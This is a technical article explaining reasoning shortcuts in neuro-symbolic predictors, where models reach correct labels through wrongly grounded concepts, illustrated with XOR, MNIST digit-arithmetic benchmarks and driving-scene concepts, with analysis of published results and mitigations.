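# How wrongly grounded concepts fail under new rules and new inputs in neuro-symbolic models

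## How a model can give right answers with wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to named facts. Much of the work on prediction tasks uses a design called the neuro-symbolic predictor. A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph, and predicts a few named properties of it, called concepts. Logical rules written by people then turn the concepts into an answer, called the label. For example, a driving model might predict whether a photograph shows a red light and whether it shows a pedestrian, then apply the rule that the car must stop if it shows either. This design is attractive because the answers follow the rules, and because people can read the concepts and reuse them for other tasks.

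The usual training procedure does not tie a concept to its name, though. Developers train the model on inputs and labels, so it can learn any concepts that lead to the right labels. A driving model can therefore report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian in the picture, and still stop every time it should. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) called this fault a reasoning shortcut and pointed out that rules and labels together may not be enough to identify the intended concepts. A model with a shortcut performs as well as a correct model on the task it was trained for. But its concepts are wrongly grounded, meaning that they respond to something other than what they are named for, and this causes errors when someone uses the concepts with other rules or when the data contains new combinations of concepts.

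### From an image to a label

The concept extractor, the network that predicts the concepts, usually outputs probabilities. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the research on shortcuts, gives the example of a dashcam image for which the extractor assigns "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. Suppose the car must stop exactly when at least one of the two is present, and the extractor treats them as independent. Then "go" requires no red light (probability 0.1) and no pedestrian (0.8), so its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of "stop" is 0.92. During training, an algorithm compares these label probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the extractor while the rules stay fixed.

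Research in this area often uses three architectures, which apply the rules differently. DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, computes the sum above, so the probability of a label is the total probability of all concept combinations that imply it. The Semantic Loss penalizes the network more as it puts more probability on concept combinations that break the rules, and it needs the rules only during training. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and train the network to make the rules as true as possible.

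All of these models can be trained with concept supervision, in which the training examples are annotated with concepts as well as labels. Developers mostly go without it, because somebody would have to mark every concept in every image. Many people also believed that the rules made this work unnecessary. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) describe and reject a loose consensus that prior knowledge ensures good concepts and that any trouble with them is an artifact of learning. The overview offers a plausible guess about why this belief comes so naturally. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol's name and meaning go together, and people expect the same of a system in which a neural network decides when the symbol is true.

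### The concept map

Defining exactly when a model's concepts are wrong requires true concepts to compare them with. Papers on shortcuts, including *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), therefore start with an account of how the data are generated. Each example begins with a combination of true concept values, g, which gives rise to an image x and determines the correct label through the rules. The developers observe x and the label but never g.

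Write β for the rules, taken as a function from concept combinations to labels. The concept map α is the function that sends each true combination g to the combination the model predicts for images with that g. A correct model predicts what is there, so its α is the identity: α(g) = g. (If the extractor is unsure, or gives different outputs for different images with the same g, α(g) is a probability distribution over combinations. Most of the theory deals with deterministic maps, which send each g to a single combination.)

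The correct label for g is β(g), and the model's label is β(α(g)). A map α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support,

where the support is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. The overview's definition also requires that the extractor can actually produce α, since a map that no setting of the network's weights can produce does no harm.

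Exclusive or, XOR for short, makes a good small example, and the overview works it through. Each image shows two bits, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data contain all four combinations, without noise. Here are three concept maps that get every label right:

| True bits | Correct XOR label | Identity | Flip | Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
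| 00 | 0 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 00 | 00 |

The flip and the collapse both have perfect label accuracy, even though the flip gets every bit of every image wrong and the collapse never predicts a 1 for the first bit.

Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps, 16 keep every label correct. The combinations 00 and 11 share the label 0, so a map can send each of them to either one without changing a label, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 choices. The same is true of 01 and 10, which share the label 1, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 maps in total. One of them is the identity, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

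### Why accuracy, more data or another architecture does not help

Label accuracy cannot separate the 16 maps because they produce the same labels on every training image and do equally well on any test set drawn from the same source. The training objective doesn't favour the right map either. Marconato, Teso and Passerini show that a model reaches the best possible score exactly when it gives probability 1 to the correct label of every example, and shortcuts can do that just as the identity does. The overview restates a 2024 result by Yang and colleagues that, unless the rules tie each label to a single concept combination, an unrestricted extractor can have zero label error while its concept error grows without bound. The flip in the XOR table is the extreme case because it gets every concept wrong without any label error.

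More data of the same kind doesn't remove the shortcuts either. The definition depends on which combinations appear in the data, so a thousand more images of 01 add no constraint beyond the first. New data help only if they contain combinations that were missing from the support. In the XOR example none are missing, so the 15 shortcuts remain even with infinitely many clean images.

Replacing DeepProbLog with a Logic Tensor Network changes how the model reasons when the extractor is unsure, but all these systems return the label that β prescribes once the extractor is certain of one combination. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, concluded from this that shortcuts are chiefly a property of the rules, and that different reasoning methods share the deterministic ones. Changing the extractor's design, however, can remove shortcuts.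 If the extractor processes each bit separately, its prediction for one bit cannot depend on the other. A constant prediction for either bit then gives wrong labels, and flipping only one bit inverts every label. Flipping both bits still gives the right labels, so this is the only one of the 15 shortcuts that remains, and it gets every concept wrong.

Shortcuts can also be mixtures of deterministic maps. A DeepProbLog model that splits probability evenly between 00 and 11 for an image of 00 still predicts the label 0 with certainty, because both combinations give that label. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues prove that for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, any weighted mixture of label-perfect maps is also optimal, although the networks in use cannot represent every mixture. The overview gives a theorem for architectures in which spreading probability across combinations with different labels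 always lowers the probability of the best label. With these architectures, a task that has no deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts of any kind.

### Counting shortcuts

The XOR count generalises. In the overview's version, the number of deterministic shortcuts in a task is

Σ over α in A of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support} − 1,

where A is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can produce, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The final −1 removes the identity. Any result above zero therefore means that the task admits a shortcut. (The overview's text puts the threshold at "greater than 1", which looks like a leftover from the 2023 version of the theorem, where the sum still included the identity.)

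The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The label depends on the image only through the true concepts.
- Each image has one definite combination of true concepts. A frame too dark for anyone to tell whether there is a pedestrian in it would violate this.
- Each combination of concepts leads to one definite label.

According to the overview, the standard digit-addition and driving benchmarks satisfy the conditions about definite concepts and labels. These conditions are still idealisations, and the one about definite concepts seems the most likely to fail outside benchmarks.

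If the training data cover all concept combinations and the extractor can produce any map, the maps that get every label right are easy to count. When n combinations lead to the same label, each can be mapped to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. Marconato, Teso and Passerini multiply these numbers over all labels. XOR gives 2² × 2² = 16 maps, as before. Inclusive or, where three of the four combinations lead to the label 1, gives 3³ × 1 = 27 maps, and all but the identity are shortcuts. The rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives each combination its own label, so the product is 1 and only the identity remains. In this setting, shortcuts disappear only if every label follows from exactly one combination, which cannot happen when there are more combinations than labels, as there are in most tasks people care about.

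The number of label-perfect maps grows quickly. With three bits and their parity as the label, four combinations lead to each label, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such maps. The total number of maps, which a brute-force search would have to cover, grows even faster, from 256 for two bits to about 16.8 million for three and roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows that, in its formulation of the problem, deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means that no known method is fast on all cases, even though a single shortcut is easy to verify once found. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

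The formula depends on the rules, the support, the set of maps the extractor can produce and, implicitly, the training objective, which determines which maps count as optimal. Remedies work by changing one of these four things.

A count describes what the labels permit, but training could still arrive at the identity. Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a small network on three-bit parity, and it learned shortcuts both in its plain form and when it was also trained to reconstruct the input from the concepts. This is a toy experiment, and the two solutions they show are little evidence of how often shortcuts occur. The overview lists many benchmark studies in which models trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, but notes that the frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

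In the preprint *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained models on arithmetic with images of handwritten digits, ten runs per task, and recorded the cases in which the label was right but the digits were wrong. There were 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, and all had the same label, the one with the multiplicative zero. Anything times zero is zero, so once one digit is zero, the other can't be inferred from the label. When Xu rewrote the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, all of these errors moved to the label where 7 had that role. The theory also allowed ambiguity in twelve other labels, but none of them produced such errors.

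So the rules determine where these errors can occur, and training produces them in only some of those places. Chance explains much of the total. Xu calculates that if each model had made its usual digit errors independently, there would have been 6.2 label-preserving cases per run, compared with the 9.4 that occurred. The 94 cases in 40,000 are scattered mistakes by models that mostly read the digits correctly, so they are weak evidence about how often training leads to a wholesale shortcut such as the flip.

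### When concepts survive reuse

Now suppose somebody takes the trained extractor, leaves it as it is, and pairs it with new rules β′. This is task reuse. For an image with true concepts g, the extractor still predicts α(g), so the new model answers β′(α(g)). The right answer is β′(g). The concepts survive the new task only if

β′(α(g)) = β′(g) for every g in the new support.

This is the training condition with β′ in place of β and the new support in place of the old. A correct model always satisfies it, since α(g) = g makes the two sides identical under any rules. A model with a shortcut satisfied it for the old rules on the old support, but training did not constrain the model in any other case, so a change in either the rules or the support can make it fail.

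Only 4 of the 16 maps that give perfect labels for XOR still do so when the rule changes to AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. α must send the image 00 to 00, because the only alternative that worked for XOR, 11, would give 1. It must send 11 to 11, because 00 would give 0. It can send 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10, since AND is 0 for both. That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps, the identity and three shortcuts. The collapse from the table answers 0 to everything, which is right on three of the four combinations and might look fairly accurate if 11 is rare. The flip is wrong on both 00 and 11.

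How much damage the new rules do depends on which combinations they separate:

| New rule for the two bits | What α must still get right | Maps that work, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the bits equal? | Nothing beyond XOR | 16 |
| Are both bits 1? (AND) | 00 and 11 | 4 |
| Does bit 1 imply bit 2? | 01 and 10 | 4 |
| Is bit 1 equal to 1? | All four combinations | 1 |

As in the top row, every shortcut still gives right answers when the new label can be computed from the old one, because the old label was right. But no shortcut is safe against all possible rules. If α(g) differs from g for some g that occurs in the new data, the rule "answer 1 exactly when the concepts are g" gives 0 where it should give 1. Someone who reuses concepts without knowing what the new rules will be therefore needs α to be the identity, or close to it.

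A model with wrong concepts can fail even when the rules stay the same, if it meets combinations of concepts that were absent from training. Suppose the XOR training data had contained 00, 01 and 10 but never 11. The labels would allow two choices of α for each combination that occurs and all four choices for α(11), so 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 maps would label the training data perfectly. When 11 appears after training, the correct label is 0. Only the 16 maps that send 11 to 00 or 11 produce that label, and the other 16 fail.

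A model can be vulnerable to one of these failures and not the other. When the extractor processes each bit separately, the XOR labels are consistent with only two mappings, the identity and the flip, even if 11 is missing from the training data. Both mappings give the right label for 11, but the flip fails when the rule changes to AND.

The condition assumes that α stays fixed. If the new images look different, for example because the handwriting has changed, the extractor may respond differently to the same true concepts, and α is then a different map from the one that training produced. This can also happen to a model with good concepts.

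### Two faults that resemble a shortcut

Machine learning researchers have long used the word "shortcut" for a different problem, a spurious correlation between features of the input and the label. If every training image with unequal bits happened to have a grey border, a network could predict the XOR label from the border and ignore the bits. In principle, adding borders to images at random would fix this. A reasoning shortcut can arise without any such correlation. The flip depends only on the actual bits in the image, so it would work just as well with the borders shuffled or removed. The overview locates the fault in the concepts, whose meaning differs from the intended one, and Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found in their experiments that shortcuts arise even when the data set is large and unbiased. Methods for finding irrelevant features can therefore find none even when the concepts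 are wrong.

Failure to generalise to new combinations is harder to distinguish from wrongly grounded concepts, because it also shows up as a concept map that is not the identity. When the training data omit 11, 32 maps predict every training label correctly. Four of these also predict the true concepts on all three combinations that occur. They are the identity and three maps that err only on 11. The other 28 get the concepts wrong on at least one of the three combinations.

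The overview's formal definition covers all 31 maps other than the identity, since it compares α with the identity on every possible combination. But the overview reserves the term "shortcut predictor" for a model whose concepts are wrong on its training data, which applies to the 28. This distinction disappears once the support contains every combination. Until then, annotating enough training images with their true concepts can reveal the 28, but it cannot reveal the other three, because their concepts are correct on all the training data.

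### What a shortcut leaves intact

Shortcuts by definition preserve accuracy on the training task, and therefore on new data from the same source with the same combinations. According to the overview, they "are not an issue" where accurate, rule-abiding predictions are the only goal, that is, where nobody will use the model for anything else or read its concepts.

A model with wrong concepts can also comply with the rules, because an architecture like DeepProbLog guarantees only that the label is consistent with the concepts the model predicts. Suppose the flip is reused for AND and given an image of 00. The extractor predicts 11, and the rule maps 11 to 1, so the model answers 1. This answer complies with the rule but is wrong, because the error occurs between the image and the concepts, and the guarantee covers only the step from predicted concepts to label.

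How strongly a model is guaranteed to follow the rules depends on its architecture, whether or not there is a shortcut. A model trained with the Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, so its predictions can break them, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The overview is not quite consistent about Logic Tensor Networks. It lists them in one passage among the systems that always follow the rules, but notes in another that their predictions may violate them.

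## Digit concepts reused for new pairs and new operations

Digit addition is the standard benchmark for neuro-symbolic predictors. A model receives two images of handwritten digits from the public MNIST dataset and has to predict their sum. The concepts are the two digits, and the rule is y = c₁ + c₂. Each training pair is labeled only with its sum, so images of a 3 and a 5 come with the label 8 but no labels for the individual digits.

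The task suits the study of reuse because MNIST labels each image with its digit. Researchers withhold these labels during training and use them afterwards to check the concepts. New tasks are also easy to create by using digit pairs missing from the training data or by replacing addition with multiplication, and the right answers are easy to work out.

In most of the experiments below, the same network processes both digits, one image at a time. As with XOR, this rules out many shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained models on all 100 digit pairs until they had 30 per architecture that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the network processed both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. Such a network can label images of 2 and 3 as 4 and 1, since both pairs add up to 5. When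 the network processed each image separately, none of the models had learned a shortcut.

Let α(c) be the digit that the network reports for an image of c. Two images of c must add up to 2c, and a network that reads them separately reports α(c) for both, so 2α(c) = 2c and α(c) = c. Such a network can therefore fit the training data with a shortcut only if some pairs are missing from it. Several benchmarks leave out pairs on purpose.

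### Four sums with six solutions

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* has a small example that uses only the even digits, in four combinations:

0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12.

Suppose the network reports the digit s for images of 0, so α(0) = s. The first sum then forces α(6) = 6 − s. Given that value, 4 + 6 = 10 forces α(4) = 4 + s. From there, 4 + 8 = 12 forces α(8) = 8 − s, and 2 + 8 = 10 forces α(2) = 2 + s. Every solution raises 0, 2 and 4 by s and lowers 6 and 8 by the same s. The network can only answer with digits from 0 to 9, so s can't be negative, and it can't exceed 5 because α(4) would then be 10 or more. This leaves six maps:

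| s | Image of 0 | Image of 2 | Image of 4 | Image of 6 | Image of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the five shortcuts gets all four sums right and all five digits wrong. Now suppose training has produced the map with s = 1, and someone gives the model four problems that it did not see in training:

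| Problem | Right answer | Model's answer with s = 1 | Error for any s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 8 | 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 |
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2s |
| 6 + 8 | 14 | 5 + 7 = 12 | −2s |
| 0 × 6 | 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 | s(6 − s) |

The additions fail because they pair digits whose errors add up instead of cancelling. In every training pair, the map raises one digit and lowers the other. In 0 + 2 it raises both, and in 6 + 8 it lowers both. The rule is still addition and each digit appeared in training, but nothing in the training data constrained these pairs.

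The multiplication fails for a different reason. The model has seen 0 and 6 together many times, and its errors on them still have opposite signs, but such errors cancel only under addition. If the map raises a by s and lowers b by s, the product is (a + s)(b − s) = ab + s(b − a − s), which is usually wrong.

A model that misreads digits can still get some new problems right. If the order of the digits doesn't matter, the even digits form 15 pairs, of which training covers four. Of the other 11, every shortcut gives the right sum for 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 and the wrong sum for the remaining nine. Someone who tested the model only on 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 would conclude that it generalises. Products can also be right by coincidence. With s = 2, the model reads 4 as 6 and 6 as 4, so it gets 4 × 6 = 24 right despite misreading both digits.

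Adding one well-chosen problem to the four training sums, however, would rule out all five shortcuts. One such problem is 0 × 6, where the error is s(6 − s), which is zero within the allowed range only when s = 0. Another is 0 + 0 = 0, which forces 2s = 0.

### Sixteen pairs out of a hundred

Marconato and colleagues built a larger version, MNIST-EvenOdd, for their 2023 experiments. It adds four sums of odd digits: 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. With both orders of each pair, the training data cover 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The odd digits behave like the even ones. Every solution raises 1 and 3 by some t from 0 to 5, and lowers 5, 7 and 9 by the same t. No training pair mixes even and odd digits, so s and t can vary independently, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 maps, 35 of them shortcuts. (The paper puts the total at 49, with seven solutions on each side, and *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic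 Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) repeats this number. But the equations allow only six per side: an image of 8, for instance, can be read as any digit from 3 to 8.)

Marconato and colleagues trained ten models per architecture, each with a network that reads the digits separately, and tested them on new images of the same 16 pairs. They measured F1, out of 100, for both labels and digits. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

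| Architecture, 2023 | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

A network that had learned nothing would get about one digit in ten right and score around 10, so these concept scores are far below chance. According to the equations, the model misreads all the even digits if s is not 0 and all the odd digits if t is not 0, so a model with a shortcut on both sides gets no digit right. A concept score near zero is therefore a sign of a consistent wrong map.

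In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network each predicted only three different digits. Two of the 35 shortcuts do this. With s = 3 and t = 2, for example, the network reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7. All eight sums then become 3 + 3, 5 + 5, 3 + 7 or 5 + 7, which give the right totals. Such a model is especially unsuited to reuse because it reads both 0 and 6 as 3, and no new rule applied to the predicted digits can tell them apart. With s = 5 and t = 0, the even digits are also misread, but no two of them are read as the same digit, so 0 and 6 can still be distinguished.

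In theory, annotating only the digits 4 and 9 should rule out every shortcut, because the equations give s = 0 if the network reads 4 correctly and t = 0 if it reads 9 correctly. Marconato and colleagues tried this, and the concept F1 stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, but rose to 21.5 for the Semantic Loss. When they also added a penalty that pushes the network to use all ten digits about equally often, the scores rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog, 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks and 41.5 for the Semantic Loss. So training can fail to find the correct map even when the training set rules out all others. The label scores also dropped in some of the combinations, which suggests that the added objectives can interfere with each other.

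*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern a year later. It introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, again averaged over ten runs, DeepProbLog had a label F1 of 94 and a concept F1 of 6. Logic Tensor Networks had 66 and 5, so its labels were unreliable too. The suite also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that a model never predicts. Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.70, which corresponds to using three of the ten digits, and DeepProbLog scored 0.61.

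Bortolotti and colleagues also tested models without fixed rules. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then learns how to turn them into labels, received 100 annotated examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Its label F1 was 89 and its concept F1 was 44, much better than the models with fixed rules, which had no such annotations. An ordinary neural network reached 57 on labels and 7 on concepts. Its concept score is harder to interpret because the researchers extracted digits from the network's internal activity with a separate method, which can add noise.

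### Training on sums, on products and on both

MNIST-AddMul, the other digit task in the 2023 experiments, comes closer to the question of new operations. It uses only three pairs, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and asks for their sum, their product or both. Marconato and colleagues trained separate models on each version:

| Training labels | DeepProbLog, label / concept F1 | Semantic Loss, label / concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks, label / concept F1 |
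| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The three sums, 1, 2 and 4, have two solutions. One is correct. The other maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4. This second solution gets all four digits wrong, which is consistent with the concept scores of zero.

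The products are 0, 0 and 3. Since 1 × 3 = 3, the network must read these two digits as 1 and 3 in some order. It must then read 0 as 0, because 0 × 1 = 0 and the other factor isn't zero. But the digit 2 occurs only in 0 × 2 = 0, and this product is right whatever the network makes of the 2. (Xu's multiplication errors gathered at the zero label for the same reason.)

This is why the scores of 76.1 and 78.1 are misleading. The confusion matrices, which show what a model predicts for each true digit, reveal that the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Network models never recognised a 2, rather than making occasional mistakes across the digits. A model that reads three of four digits perfectly and always misses the fourth gets an average F1 of about 75. DeepProbLog did worse because it got every digit wrong except 0. Swapping 1 and 3 produces exactly this result, since 3 × 1 is also 3.

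Training on both sums and products removes the ambiguity that either leaves on its own. The products require α(0) = 0, and with this fixed, the sums give α(1) = 1, α(2) = 2 and then α(3) = 3. Only this correct solution fits both sets of labels, and all three architectures found it.

These experiments are indirect evidence about reuse, because none of them tested an extractor trained on one operation, unchanged, on the other. But the equations show what would happen. The shortcut for sums turns 0 × 1 into 1 × 0 = 0, which is right, but it turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 3 into 0 × 4 = 0, which are both wrong. An extractor that learned from products and misidentifies only the 2 would get 0 + 1 and 1 + 3 right but 0 + 2 wrong, and its 100% accuracy on products would not reveal this error. The extractor trained on both operations should work for any operation on the digits 0 to 3, including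 on pairs it has not seen, such as 2 and 3. The results don't extend to digits above 3, which it has never seen.

### Labels and digits on unseen pairs

The scores so far come from new images of familiar pairs. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* reports an early figure for unfamiliar pairs. DeepProbLog models were trained on the four even sums and then on sums of odd digits, and tested on 4,000 examples with new pairs, such as an odd digit with an even one. Without concept supervision, they got about 10% of the sums right. The main text of the rsbench paper gives out-of-distribution scores only for a driving task, although the suite includes the digit data needed for such a test.

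*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives more complete figures, reporting label and digit accuracy on both familiar and new pairs. It uses MNIST-EvenOdd and a similar task, MNIST-Half, whose sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums identify 0 and 1, but the other two allow shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) counts three digit maps that fit all four sums. One of the two wrong maps reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

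The comparison covers DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, as well as BEARS, a 2024 method that combines several models so that their disagreement can reveal ambiguous concepts. Figures are percentages:

| Task and model | Labels, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Labels, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half, DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 39.0 |
| Half, Semantic Loss | 99.6 | 42.9 | 0.5 | 38.9 |
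| Half, BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| Half, diffusion, unconditional | 99.1 | 79.4 | 10.9 | 57.2 |
| Half, diffusion, conditional | 99.1 | 71.2 | 28.3 | 61.8 |
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 97.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| EvenOdd, BEARS with DeepProbLog | 92.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| EvenOdd, diffusion, unconditional | 97.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
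| EvenOdd, diffusion, conditional | 98.3 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the older methods' results on MNIST-Half. Every shortcut here reads 0 and 1 correctly and misreads 2, 3 and 4. The four sums correspond to seven ordered pairs, which contain 14 digits, six of them 0s or 1s. If the pairs are equally common, a model with such a shortcut reads 6/14 (42.9%) of the digits correctly. The digits from 0 to 4 form 18 other ordered pairs, in which 14 of the 36 digits (38.9%) are 0s or 1s. The model still gets the right sum for only one of these 18 pairs (5.6%), 1 + 1. DeepProbLog scored 42.8%, 39.0% and 5.8% on these three measures.

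The network classifies digits in new pairs just as it did before. Digit accuracy falls slightly because the new pairs contain more of the digits it misclassifies. Label accuracy falls from 98% to 6% because the digit errors no longer cancel out.

The Semantic Loss models got even 1 + 1 wrong. In the 2023 version of this architecture, an extra trained layer turns the concepts into labels. If the later runs used the same design, this layer never had an example with the sum 2, so it would have had no reason to predict it. MNIST-EvenOdd shows the same contrast. Under most of its shortcuts, 8 of the 84 new ordered pairs still get the right sum, or 9.5%. These are 0 + 8, 2 + 6, 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 in both orders, and they all add up to 8, a label that never occurs in training. DeepProbLog, which applies the rule of addition to whatever digits it predicts, got 7.3% right, and the Semantic Loss got almost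 nothing. (The digit scores fit less well. A fixed map that misreads every digit should score near zero on new pairs too, and not 7%.)

### What later methods have improved

The diffusion model is meant to address a weakness of the older architectures, most of which predict each concept independently and so can't represent every mixture of shortcuts. If an XOR label shows only that two digits differ, for example, the sensible prediction is to put half the probability on (0, 1) and half on (1, 0). A model with independent concepts can't do this, because if it gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it also puts a quarter of the probability on (0, 0) and a quarter on (1, 1), which have the wrong label. To make the label certain, it has to put all the probability on either (0, 1) or (1, 0), even though that pair may be wrong.

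van Krieken and colleagues avoid this by having the model fill in the digits one at a time. It starts with both digits blank, predicts one from the images, and then predicts the other from the images and the digit it has already filled in. This lets it represent "either 0 and 1, or 1 and 0". During training, an extra term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several digit pairs. The conditional version in the table spreads it only over pairs that give the known sum. The unconditional version, which is easier to compute, ignores the sum.

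This helped substantially on MNIST-Half. The conditional version classified 62% of the digits in new pairs correctly, compared with 39% for DeepProbLog, and got 28% of the sums right, compared with 6%. The unconditional version classified more digits correctly than the conditional one on familiar pairs (79% against 71%) but did worse on new pairs, so choosing between them by digit accuracy on familiar pairs would have been a mistake.

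On MNIST-EvenOdd the gains were much smaller. The conditional version read a fifth of the digits correctly on familiar pairs, and its sums on new pairs were almost all wrong. This may be a side effect of using one digit to help predict the other, since the model can learn that pairs always add up to 6, 10 or 12. The researchers take the most common answer among many samples from the model, but found that other ways of combining the samples may improve results on new pairs.

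The clearer improvement is in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two, so a model that is 90% confident and right 20% of the time has a gap of 70 points. On familiar pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd, the error for the digits was 81 points with DeepProbLog and 2.6 with the conditional diffusion model. On MNIST-Half it fell from 69 to 4.6. For new pairs it fell from more than 85 to about 11 on both tasks, though the paper prints the same figure for each, 11.17 ± 1.35, so one may be a copying error. Most of these concepts are still too unreliable to reuse, but the diffusion model's low confidence at least gives a warning, which DeepProbLog's scores did not.

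Other methods resolve the ambiguity by adding information. Takemura and Inoue write the rules for MNIST-Half so that each sum allows only the intended pair of digits. For example, when the sum is 5, any answer other than 2 and 3 violates the rules. No shortcut fits these rules, but success with them wouldn't show that a model can learn digits from sums alone. The rules hold only for the training pairs, since 1 + 4 is also 5, so anyone who reuses the extractor on new pairs would have to replace them.

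*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead adds one labelled image per digit. It uses prototypical networks, which classify an image by how close it is to labelled examples in a learned space. With these ten images, the digit accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 13% to 95%, and concept collapse fell from 80% to zero. The 13% baseline shows that the set-up differs from the 2023 experiments, so the gain isn't directly comparable with theirs. But the result fits the equations, in which one correct even digit and one correct odd digit are enough to rule out every shortcut. In 2023, labels for 4 and 9 had almost no effect on the same architecture when researchers added them as an ordinary training term, so how a model uses its few labelled images seems to matter as much as having them.

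## Driving scenes, real and simulated

The digit benchmarks have two concepts and one rule, so their shortcuts are easy to work out by hand. Researchers have also looked for shortcuts in a more complex task, in which a model predicts from a dashcam image what the car may do. Most of this work uses either BDD-OIA, which contains frames of real traffic, or SDD-OIA, which imitates BDD-OIA with computer-generated scenes so that researchers can choose what appears in them.

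### Twenty-one concepts and four actions

Yiran Xu and colleagues published BDD-OIA in 2020. They took its frames from BDD-100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos from the University of California, Berkeley, and picked complicated scenes in which more than one action is possible. There are 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. The label consists of four yes-or-no answers, one for each action, and people annotated every frame by hand with both the actions and the reasons for them. These reasons are the 21 binary concepts:

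| Action | Concepts in favour | Concepts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move forward | green light, traffic ahead to follow, clear road | any reason to stop |
| Stop | red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle | |
| Turn left | left lane, green light for the left, traffic to follow on the left | no left lane, obstacle on the left, solid line on the left |
| Turn right | the same three for the right | the same three for the right |

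Marconato and colleagues wrote the traffic rules for their 2023 experiments. If any of the six reasons to stop applies, the car must stop and may not move forward. A turn is allowed if at least one concept supports it and none counts against it. Other rules keep the concepts consistent with each other. For example, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.

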